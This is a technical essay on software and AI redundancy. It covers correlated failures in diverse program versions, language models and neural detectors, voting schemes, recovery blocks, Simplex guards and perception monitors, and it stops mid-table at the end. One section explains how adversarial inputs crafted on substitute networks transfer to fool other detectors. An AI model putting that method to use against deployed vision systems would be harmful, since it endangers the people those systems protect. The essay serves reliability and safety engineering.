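The variance is a penalty for drawing both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the two teams have to work differently, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own function for difficulty, d_A and d_B, and

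P(both fail) = E[d_A] × E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B)

The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B too. It can be negative if the demands that are hard for one method are mostly easy for the other, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose that each method has a difficulty of 0.5 on 1 per cent of demands and 0 on the rest, as in the earlier example, but that the two sets of hard demands can differ. If they don't overlap, the programs never fail together, and the covariance is −0.000025. If they overlap completely, the joint failure rate is 0.0025 again. The joint failure rate equals the rate predicted by independence if 1 per cent of the demands that are hard for A are also hard for B. If the overlap is 10 per cent, joint failures are ten times as frequent as independence predicts, and a tenth as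 frequent as with complete overlap.

To claim independence or better, designers must know which demands each method handles badly and show that the two sets hardly overlap. Using two programming languages isn't enough if the difficulty lies in the geometry of the problem. Littlewood and colleagues note that designers seldom have this knowledge. Designers may know that a method makes certain mistakes more likely, but not how often those mistakes will cause a failure in service. The two methods should also be about equally reliable. If method B is much less reliable than method A, two programs written with A may be more reliable together than a mixed pair, even though the mixed pair is more diverse.

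Measurements so far give little reason to expect negative covariance by default. Littlewood and Miller found positive covariance when they treated the two universities in the 1986 experiment as two methods. They found negative covariance in data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

Writing each version with a different method is a safer choice for some architectures than for others. In a reactor protection system with two channels, either of which can shut the plant down, an accident happens only if both fail. If the versions are equally reliable, using two different methods should do better on average than using one. With majority voting, different methods can do worse. Suppose that methods A, B and C each produce a program that fails on 1 per cent of demands, and that each pair of programs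 fails together on a different 0.5 per cent. Two of the three programs are then wrong on 1.5 per cent of demands, so the vote fails more often than any single program. If all three programs were written with one method and failed on the same 1 per cent of demands, the vote would fail on only that 1 per cent.

Testing can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off between debugging each version to make it more reliable and keeping the versions different. If two teams debug against the same tests, they remove the faults those tests reveal, and their versions may still share the faults the tests miss.

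### What industry concluded

Some manufacturers adopted software diversity and others rejected it, but regulators did not let them simply multiply the versions' failure rates. Airbus put dissimilar software in its fly-by-wire computers, but according to Littlewood and colleagues, the aircraft's certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that it relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. It used different types of processor instead. Under the civil aviation guidelines of 1992, a manufacturer could offer diversity in place of some other assurance work only if it demonstrated the specific benefit.

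As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no report of a catastrophic failure due to software design faults in the safety-critical systems that used diverse versions, but those systems might have been nearly as safe with one carefully developed version. In an experiment with professional programmers, a second version masked about 70 per cent of the first one's failures, although the team might have achieved as much by spending the money on improving the first version.

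Cost has long been the main practical obstacle, since writing N versions costs roughly N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. This makes a larger N affordable, but a larger N brings no improvement in the example with a difficulty of 0.5.

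Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot assume that two versions with a failure probability of 10⁻³ each make a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and that they "must actually measure the reliability of this system". But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical systems, no experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

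## How far neural networks and language models fail together

Littlewood and colleagues' advice to measure the combined system also applies to trained networks, but not every proposal follows it. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends voting among several AI modules, arguing that ensembles (groups of networks whose outputs a program combines) consist of "models that make independent errors". It suggests giving the modules different architectures, different subsets of the training data or different random starting weights. These methods cost much less than hiring a second team of programmers. Several research groups have measured how much the errors differ.

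### More networks or more cameras

A car maker could back up its pedestrian detector with a second network that processes the same image, or with a second camera that feeds the same network. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared these options in Carla, a driving simulator that records the position of every object. They fitted a simulated car with five cameras in a row, 30 centimetres apart, and collected 2,000 images from each. In one set-up, a single network, YOLOv8n, processed images from up to five cameras. In the other, up to five networks with different architectures processed the image from the centre camera.

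The usual scores for object detectors are calculated from a single list of boxes, so for a group of networks they depend on the voting rule that merges the lists. Nagao and Machida therefore counted errors before any vote. An error was either an object that a network missed or a box with no matching object. For each image, they calculated the share of all objects and false boxes that every network got wrong. No voting rule can correct those errors, so this share limits how much voting can help.

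| Versions | Every version wrong: one network, more cameras | Every version wrong: one camera, more networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

In the experiment, adding a second network removed as many shared errors as adding four cameras. Each further network helped less, and the fifth cut the shared error rate by only 0.6 percentage points. All five networks were wrong on about one item in 23. If each had got a fifth of the items wrong independently, all five would have been wrong on about one in 3,000.

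How often two networks failed together depended heavily on their architectures. Nagao and Machida also tested every pair from a pool of seven networks, three of which belonged to the YOLO family. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n were both wrong on 14.5 per cent of items, and at least one of them was wrong on 23.2 per cent. The average of these two shares, about 19 per cent, is the two networks' mean error rate. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 3.6 per cent of items, a quarter of the actual figure. The best pair, FCOS and SSD, had similar individual error rates but were both wrong on only 7.1 per cent of items, which is still nearly twice the rate expected if errors were independent.

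Some of the remaining errors may be impossible for any network to avoid. The simulator lists every object automatically, and Nagao and Machida mention a few that no version ever detected. The comparison also puts the extra cameras at a disadvantage, because the correct answers were based on the centre camera's view. An object may be hidden from a camera 60 centimetres to the side, or appear in a different place. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that different architectures help, but little evidence about adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar. It also did not test the effect of different training data.

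Voting recovered only part of the possible gain. The best single network scored 0.588 on mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 of how well a system finds objects and places boxes around them. Four networks scored 0.609 when the system kept every box that at least half of them agreed on, but adding a fifth lowered the score to 0.559. Keeping only the boxes that all five agreed on lowered it to 0.410. For pedestrians, a car maker might prefer to act on a box from any one network, since missing a person is worse than braking needlessly, but the car would then brake for every network's false alarms.

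Engineers are also considering such votes for trains and aircraft. In his slides for IFIP WG 10.4, Traverse lists a vote, with a question mark, among the safeguards for the AI "virtual co-pilot". His references include a 2025 paper by Philippe Jass and Carsten Thomas on N-version architectures for railway segmentation. In segmentation, neural networks label the pixels of an image, for example as track or background.

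### Attacks that work on more than one network

Deliberate attacks are another kind of evidence that networks share weaknesses. Training uses a calculation to adjust a network's weights, and an attacker can adapt it to find which way to shift each pixel to increase the network's error. The resulting picture, called an adversarial input, may look unchanged to a person, but the network mislabels it.

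Since about 2013, researchers have repeatedly found that adversarial inputs transfer. A picture designed to fool one network often fools others too, including networks with a different architecture or different training images. How often this happens varies widely with the networks and the method of attack. An attacker without access to a car's detector can therefore train a substitute, search for pictures that fool it, and try those on the car. Attackers can also search for a picture that fools several substitutes at once, since such a picture is more likely to fool a whole group of networks that vote.

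Attacks that transfer between separately trained networks show that the networks can share weaknesses that ordinary test images don't reveal. They don't show how often the networks will fail together in normal traffic, because an attacker searches for inputs that a camera might never record by chance. Transfer is therefore a strong argument against relying on a vote for security, but a weaker one against using a vote to catch accidental errors.

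### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Comparing two versions does not reveal an error if both give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models do this, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One, from the company HuggingFace, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford University's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

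When both models in a pair were wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Suppose a system accepts an answer only when two models agree, and both models are wrong on the same 10 per cent of questions. At the Helm rate, the system would accept a wrong answer on 6 per cent of all questions and detect a disagreement on the other 4 per cent.

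Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Having the same developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, and having the same base architecture raised it by about 8 points on HuggingFace. Agreement also rose with accuracy. On Helm, they estimate that two models of average accuracy from different developers agree in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, compared with about 74 per cent if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. On HuggingFace the rise was smaller, from 40 to 45 per cent. A separate group led by Goel, whose work Kim and colleagues discuss, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

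Buying models from different companies is a weak guarantee of diversity. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

The questions may explain part of the agreement. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that good models may prefer options that are nearly right. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figures, because models that give a correct answer marked as wrong would be counted as sharing an error. This would affect the most accurate models most, since they make few real errors. Kim and colleagues found similar behaviour in a task without fixed options, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. The models' ratings differed from human ratings, and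 these differences had an average correlation of about 0.65 between pairs of models from different companies. However, human ratings of CVs are subjective, so some of these differences may not be errors.

Shared errors also matter when engineers use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. The inflation was largest for models from the grader's own developer.

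### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

The models on those leaderboards date from 2025 or earlier. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with newer ones. They gave the original anti-missile specification to five coding agents, which use a language model to write and test programs. The 23 underlying models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in all. Of these, 48 passed the entry check used in 1986 and were then tested on a million random inputs.

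These programs were better than the students'. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, compared with six of 27 in 1986, and the average failure rate was 0.04 per cent instead of 0.07 per cent. But at least two programs still failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. This comparison understates the dependence, because most of the 115 come from one very poor program that failed 10,469 times and would often have coincided with the others by chance. Among the Pascal programs alone, there were 419 coincident failures, when fewer than three would be expected.

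Changing the agent or the programming language did not reliably prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of programs in which the two programs came from different agents and each had failed at least once. In 87 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The smallest circle that contains three points doesn't always pass through all of them, but many programs calculated the circle that does. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) lie almost in a line and fit inside a circle of radius 1. The circle that passes through all three has a radius of about 5. If the allowed radius is 2, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

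Ron and colleagues then simulated a vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. The vote was effective against unusual mistakes, since no group failed more than 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times.

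Voting did not protect against the common mistake. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times. If all 18 contained the circle mistake, 5,406 of the groups included at least two of them, enough to outvote a correct program. The mistake would then account for nearly all of the 5,452 groups that failed at least once. Choosing a better agent would have been more effective than voting, because none of the 11 qualifying programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed. But a developer without a reference program to test against would not have known which agent to choose.

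This experiment used a single specification, and the models may have trained on texts about its difficulties, which researchers have been writing about since the 1980s. Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, instead used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote programs for each problem in five languages, with three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then checked whether the remaining ones failed on the same inputs.

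If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should fail about F₁F₂/T tests together. If each fails six of 30 tests, for example, that would be 1.2 tests. On ordinary inputs, about 66 per cent of the pairs failed together significantly more often than this. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the figure was 72 per cent. The excess makes a voter less effective whatever its cause, but part of it arises because some tests are harder than others, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. Separating ordinary inputs from edge cases reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

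Voting among five programs raised the average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from one model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain. Mixing programming languages helped slightly, and changing the instructions, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Yet the single-model groups were more reliable in absolute terms, at 0.94. Littlewood and colleagues described the same trade-off between quality and variety for human programmers.

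Pato Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models were more likely than weak ones to fail on different inputs from other models. This result and that of Kim and colleagues seem to conflict but can both be true, because Kim and colleagues measured whether models that both fail give the same wrong answer, not whether programs fail on the same tests. Two strong models might rarely fail on the same question but still choose the same wrong answer when they do. The 2026 experiment also included only a few strong models, so most of its comparisons for a strong model were with weaker ones. Neither result justifies assuming that failures will become more independent as models improve.

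### A million steps without an error

The most impressive success of redundancy in language models used only one model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied redundancy to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will on average make its first mistake after about 100 moves.

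Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into single moves. For each move, a program sent the model a separate request containing the rules, a general strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model had to reply with the next move and the resulting position. Each request was short, so the model didn't have to work through a record of thousands of earlier moves.

The program sent the same request several times and counted identical replies as votes. It stopped when one answer was k votes ahead of every other. To see how well this works, suppose that each reply is right with probability p and that there is only one possible wrong answer. If the right answer wins after a wrong votes, it has received a + k votes. For any particular order of votes, this has probability pᵃ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵃ. Exchanging right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability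 pᵃ(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is always (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second, however long the vote lasts. Therefore

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a task of s steps with independent errors, the chance of a perfect run is this probability multiplied by itself s times:

P(perfect run) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With p = 0.99 and all 1,048,575 steps, the results are:

| Required lead k | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a perfect run | Average number of replies needed |
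|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 million |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.1 million |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.3 million |

Increasing the lead from three to four raises the chance of a perfect run from about a third to near certainty, but requires a third more replies. At this accuracy, an ordinary two-out-of-three vote goes wrong about three times in 10,000, which would mean roughly 300 wrong moves.

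In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive model, and required a lead of three. The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, and at that rate the formula predicts a 99.9 per cent chance of a perfect run. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

It also discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format. In early tests, the researchers had used a program to repair badly formatted replies, but found that these often contained faulty reasoning as well. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. Discarding these replies hardly changed the average error rate, because they were rare. The main benefit was fewer shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. With repaired replies and a generous length limit,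 there were many more such steps, and discarding suspicious replies reduced the number.

### Why identical copies worked

Meyerson and colleagues took every vote from the same weights, so they were using identical copies, which don't help against a design fault that the same input triggers every time. The copies helped because most of the model's mistakes didn't recur every time. The model chooses tokens partly at random, so an unlucky choice early in a reply can make the rest of it wrong, but another reply to the same request usually avoids the mistake. Such errors behave much like von Neumann's random malfunctions. Identical copies of a car's detector don't have this advantage, because the detector's output involves no random draw.

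Three features of the puzzle made the method possible. The steps were small enough for the model to get nearly all of them right. Replies had a fixed format, so a simple program could detect malformed ones and count identical answers. And at every step, the right answer was more likely than any particular wrong one, which Meyerson and colleagues give as the main condition for the method.

Small steps help the vote as well as accuracy. If each reply contained 100 moves instead of one, a model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would get the whole sequence right only 37 per cent of the time. The wrong replies would differ in many ways, so the program would need far more replies before one answer was clearly ahead. The researchers calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per reply.

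The puzzle was also unusually convenient. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out, and they admit that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle. They knew the correct move at every step, which let them measure the error rate on a sample before choosing k. In a preliminary experiment, they had a model break multiplication problems into smaller tasks itself, with votes on both the breakdown and the answers. It solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step toward tasks that researchers have prepared less thoroughly, although each multiplication problem still has exactly one right answer.

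Even in the puzzle, some steps were much harder than others. Step 10,241 took 18 votes, more than any other. Each peg's disks were listed from bottom to top, but in some replies the model treated the first disk on one peg's list as the top one and moved disk 13 onto disk 14, although disk 2 was on top. These replies agreed on the wrong move but wrote the new position differently, some putting disk 13 at the beginning of the list and others at the end. The program required exact matches, so it counted them as two separate answers. The right answer won, and this split may have helped.

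### When voting makes the error more certain

The formula for the vote also shows what happens if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose that on some step the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 60 per cent of the time:

| Required lead k | Right answer wins if p = 0.6 | Right answer wins if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
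| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

More votes make the most common answer more certain to win, whether or not it is right. If p were 0.4 at a single step, the chance of a perfect run would be at most 23 per cent with a lead of three and 2 per cent with a lead of ten, however accurate the model was on the other million steps. An average accuracy of 99 per cent doesn't rule out such steps, and engineers who calibrate the system on a random sample may never encounter one. Rewording the request or using several different models may help if that makes the right answer the most common one again. The circle mistake shows that a majority of three programs can be wrong even when they come from different developers.

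Some jobs in critical systems resemble the puzzle. The electricity company's agent might install an update on 10,000 servers by following a written procedure. Each step could be a single command in a fixed format, and another program could confirm the server's state before the next step. Copying meter readings into a form or comparing a list of switch positions with a plan is similar. Mistakes in these tasks are mostly slips that the model would usually avoid on another attempt. The vote must happen before the agent acts, since a wrong command can't always be undone.

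Voting can reinforce a wrong diagnosis of an unfamiliar alarm. If the symptoms look like a common fault but have a rare cause, most replies may name the common fault. Voting would also reinforce an error if every model misread an ambiguous written instruction in the same way. The pedestrian detector could have this problem with the woman carrying a sheet of cardboard if most available networks miss her.

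Traverse's roles for AI in the cockpit cover both kinds of task. The "advisor" could use a vote to extract an altitude from a clearly written air traffic control message, where only one number is right. The "savior" would have to invent a solution to an emergency that nobody had planned for. Its proposals might all differ, leaving the vote without a winner, or they might agree because the model makes the same wrong assumption every time. The crew couldn't tell from a unanimous vote whether the answer was right.

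## Whether a wrong output can be caught in time

When several models agree on a wrong answer, comparing their outputs won't expose the error. The system can instead check each output against something else, such as a rule it must satisfy or a separate measurement, and keep a fallback ready for outputs that fail. How much this helps depends largely on what share of wrong outputs the check catches.

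### How good a check has to be

Suppose a component gives a wrong output with probability p on each demand, and a check catches a share c of the wrong outputs in time. The probability of an undetected failure is then

p(1 − c)

If p = 0.001, c must be 0.999999 to reach one in a billion, which means that only one error in a million can go uncaught.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a check is this good, engineers would need to test it on about three million errors, and it would have to catch every one. They can produce that many flipped bits by fault injection, but they can't do the same for a pedestrian detector's mistakes, because the sample would have to represent mistakes that nobody has thought of. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, advised NASA to assume that a component with a design fault may do anything, including producing "plausible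 but subtly misleading results". He added that after many system failures, investigators found that earlier tests had triggered the same fault but nobody had recognised the error.

The check also has to be quick. Suppose a monitor checks ten images a second and raises an alarm only after five suspicious ones in a row. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres in that half second. If the car then has too little room to brake, the alarm counts as a miss.

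False alarms also matter, because a check that rejected every output would have perfect coverage but be useless. Let f be the share of correct outputs that the check rejects. With p = 0.001, c = 0.99 and f = 0.01, 100,000 demands produce about 100 wrong outputs, of which the check catches 99. It also rejects about 999 correct outputs, so about ten in every eleven alarms are false. At ten demands a second, the car would have a false alarm about every ten seconds.

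Each false alarm triggers a fallback that can itself go wrong. If the fallback fails with probability q after a real error and r after a false alarm, the whole arrangement fails with probability

p(1 − c) + pcq + (1 − p)fr

With q = 0.01, r = 0.001 and the other values as before, each of the three terms is about 0.00001. Even a check that caught every error would therefore prevent only about a third of the failures. Most checks have an adjustable threshold, and making it stricter raises both c and f, so past a certain point a stricter check makes the system less safe.

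Detectors that learn what is normal fall far short of a coverage of c = 0.999999. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) surveys several that monitor the messages between a car's computers for signs of an attack. One of them, INDRA, is a neural network trained to reconstruct normal sequences of messages, and it raises an alarm when it reconstructs a sequence badly. It detected more than 80 per cent of attacks across many types, with a false alarm rate below 1 per cent. A later detector, TENET, missed about a third fewer attacks. Such detectors are worthwhile as one defence among several, but a check with 80 per cent coverage still leaves a fifth of failures undetected.

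### Recovery blocks

The classic way to combine a check with a fallback in software is the recovery block, which Brian Randell developed at Newcastle in the early 1970s. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, first published in 1975, wanted programs to cope with leftover design faults and not merely with occasional hardware malfunctions. The lecture notes *Backward error recovery* describe the steps:

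1. When the program enters the block, it starts saving the old value of every shared variable that it changes.
2. It runs the preferred version of the code, called the primary.
3. An acceptance test examines the result. If the result passes, the program leaves the block.
4. If the result fails the test or the primary crashes, the program restores the saved values and runs an alternate, which is a different version of the code.
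5. This continues until a result passes or no alternates remain, in which case the program reports an error.

A recovery block can work with two versions, whereas a vote that masks errors needs at least three. But a recovery block also needs an acceptance test, and Avižienis points out that engineers have to write a separate one for every service, while a single voting program can serve many purposes.

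Sorting a list is an ideal case for catching a wrong output in time. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, imagines a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that engineers have verified. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks the order in one pass. For 1,000 items this takes 999 comparisons, while the slow program could need about half a million. If the fast program gets the order wrong or misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list. The final order is therefore right whatever does the fast sorting, which Sha notes could even be a person.

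This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. But checking whether a detector has found all the pedestrians in an image is about as hard as finding them, and a program that could do it reliably could be used as the detector itself.

Melliar-Smith writes that recovery blocks depend on a correct specification, a test that recognises errors and a working recovery mechanism. The alternates must also be independent of one another and of the test. He trusted this last assumption least. If a car maker trained an acceptance test on the same images as its detector, the test might accept the outputs that the detector gets wrong. Melliar-Smith also excluded "intelligent" systems, which determine their own goals and algorithms, because in 1983 nobody understood them well enough to consider their reliability.

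Even so, the recovery block suits the electricity company's agent fairly well. Before the agent changes a server, a conventional program can save the configuration. Afterwards, it can test whether the server still responds and whether the passwords are still private, and restore the old configuration if either test fails. But restoring the server doesn't recall an email the agent has sent, or undo what other computers did after reading the faulty settings. Melliar-Smith considered it a major open problem to recover programs that interact while they run.

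### The Simplex architecture

For a machine in motion, there may be no way to test whether a command is correct, because several steering angles can be equally acceptable. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, which he described in a 2001 article called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, replaces that test with an easier one. The question is whether the machine could still be brought to safety after carrying out the command. His student Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a combination of two algorithms that keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The architecture has four elements:

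- The complex controller performs well, but nobody can verify it. It may be a neural network.
- The simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified it.
- The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe.
- The switching rule predicts, at short intervals, where the machine will be at the next check if it carries out the complex controller's command. If that state is in the recoverable region, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

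Suppose a driverless shuttle on an isolated track is approaching a barrier. The simple controller does nothing but brake, at 4 metres per second squared. If the brakes act without delay, a shuttle moving at v metres per second needs v²/8 metres to stop, so the recoverable region consists of all states in which the distance d to the barrier satisfies

d ≥ v²/8

At 10 metres per second, the shuttle needs 12.5 metres to stop. Suppose a neural network commands it to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and the switching rule checks commands ten times a second. By the next check, the shuttle would have travelled 1.01 metres and reached 10.2 metres per second, from which it needs 13.0 metres to stop. The rule therefore accepts the command only if the barrier is more than about 14 metres away. At 13.5 metres, it rejects the command and the shuttle brakes, stopping a metre short of the barrier.

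This calculation depends on the brakes and the sensor that measures the distance, but not on the network's weights or training. If the rails are icy and the brakes can slow the shuttle at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop. At a distance of 20 metres, the rule would still let the network's commands through, although a collision would already be unavoidable.

For a machine with many variables, engineers can rarely write the recoverable region as one short formula. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues find the region using a function that is positive in every unsafe state and can't rise from below zero to above zero while the simple controller is running. A machine that starts where the function is negative therefore stays safe under that controller. If the region they find is smaller than the true one,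 the system is still safe, but the simple controller takes over more often than necessary.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an in-service example. Its normal control software is sophisticated, while its secondary software is based on control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which airlines had used for more than 25 years. To benefit from both, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise, even when the normal controller is in control.

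The best-known results from flight come from a guard that monitors human pilots. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground, perhaps after blacking out in a tight turn, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control. Because it acts so late, it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. Its developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots. This is strong evidence that a guard can take over in time from a component that nobody can verify, in this case the pilot, but the hazard was unusually easy to check for because the ground doesn't move and is already mapped.

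### A network with a list of its mistakes

Engineers can do better still for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, because its original table gives the right advice for every encounter. Its neural networks imitate the table imperfectly. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* presents encounters that end in a collision when an aircraft follows the networks' advice, even with perfect sensors and ideal manoeuvres.

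Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, explain how it works:

1. The designers divide the possible encounters into small boxes along the grid lines of the table. Each box covers a narrow range of distances, directions and headings.
2. For each box, a verification program works out what advice the network could give anywhere inside it and compares this with the table.
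3. If the program can't confirm that the two agree, the designers store the table's entries for that box in a "safety net".
4. In flight, a check module looks up the current encounter in the safety net. If the encounter falls in a stored box, the system uses the table's advice, and otherwise it uses the network's.

Damour and colleagues tried this on a reduced problem with fixed speeds and 304,000 boxes. Their two best configurations agreed with the table 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of the time, and storing the exceptions took only 162 and 39 kilobytes.

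This design finds errors before flight, unlike a monitor that checks outputs during flight. It finds every disagreement with the table within the encounters it covers, so its coverage there is c = 1. If the verification program rejects a box where the network was right, the system falls back on the table's own advice, so the mistaken rejection uses only a little extra memory.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, rebuilt the design using open-source imitations of a horizontal and a vertical collision-avoidance system. They checked every point on the tables' grids instead of boxes, about 2.2 million points for the horizontal system and 36.5 million for the vertical one. On average, the horizontal networks were right at 99.65 per cent of the points and the vertical networks at 97.77 per cent. With the exceptions added, the horizontal system took up 4.8 megabytes and the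 vertical one 223 megabytes, nearly all of it for exceptions. On a workstation, each produced advice in less than 50 microseconds on average, when one second would have been fast enough. A less accurate network would be just as safe but would need a longer list of exceptions.

This also satisfies EASA's demand for a guarantee of generalisation without needing a statistical estimate, because the designers have checked every input on the grid. When an encounter falls between grid points, though, the rebuilt system rounds it to the nearest one, whereas the original tables interpolate. The boxes in the 2021 design don't leave this gap. It is also uncertain whether the rebuilt system can scale up, since Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each part of the system, compared with about 54,000 in theirs. Either version also reproduces any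 bad advice in the table.

If a complete table exists, engineers may not need a network at all. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compresses the tables without changing any of the advice. A binary decision diagram turns a table into branching yes-or-no questions and stores repeated branches only once. Because the copy is exact, there are no disagreements to catch. The hybrid therefore demonstrates complete coverage well, but on a problem that may not require a learned component.

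### Monitors for perception

The pedestrian detector has no table of right answers to check its output against, and a guard that relies on that output has no separate measurement like the shuttle's measurement of distance.

Engineers can surround the component with several kinds of check. The safety-argument templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), commissioned by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, include an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. For a car, these might check whether the weather is within the operational domain, whether the cameras are working and whether the planned path is safe. None of these checks would necessarily reveal a pedestrian the detector missed in good weather with a working camera.

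Developers have therefore tried to predict from the network itself when its output will be wrong. One approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs. The network turns each image into a list of intermediate numbers, and a monitor measures how far this list is from the lists for the training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

A monitor can also reject outputs with low confidence. An image classifier typically gives each category a raw score and converts the scores into confidence values that add up to 1. For example, raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "post" become about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. The values add up to 1 even if the image shows something that belongs to none of the categories, so an unfamiliar object can receive a high confidence value. If the detector misses a pedestrian and draws no box around her, the monitor has no confidence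 value to examine.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting wrong outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin et al., 2023) makes this argument and finds that good results on unfamiliar inputs can give a misleading impression of how well a monitor catches errors. Suppose a network gets 40 of 100 unfamiliar images wrong, along with 20 of 900 familiar ones. A monitor that flags every unfamiliar image and nothing else would catch only 40 of the 60 errors, or two thirds, and would raise 60 false alarms.

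Bondavalli's experiments from 2024 show how large the difference can be. He tested classifiers that can refuse to answer, on the principle that a missing answer is easier to handle than a wrong one. In one comparison, the same image classifier had either a check on its inputs or a check on its outputs:

| | Input check | Output check |
|---|---|---|
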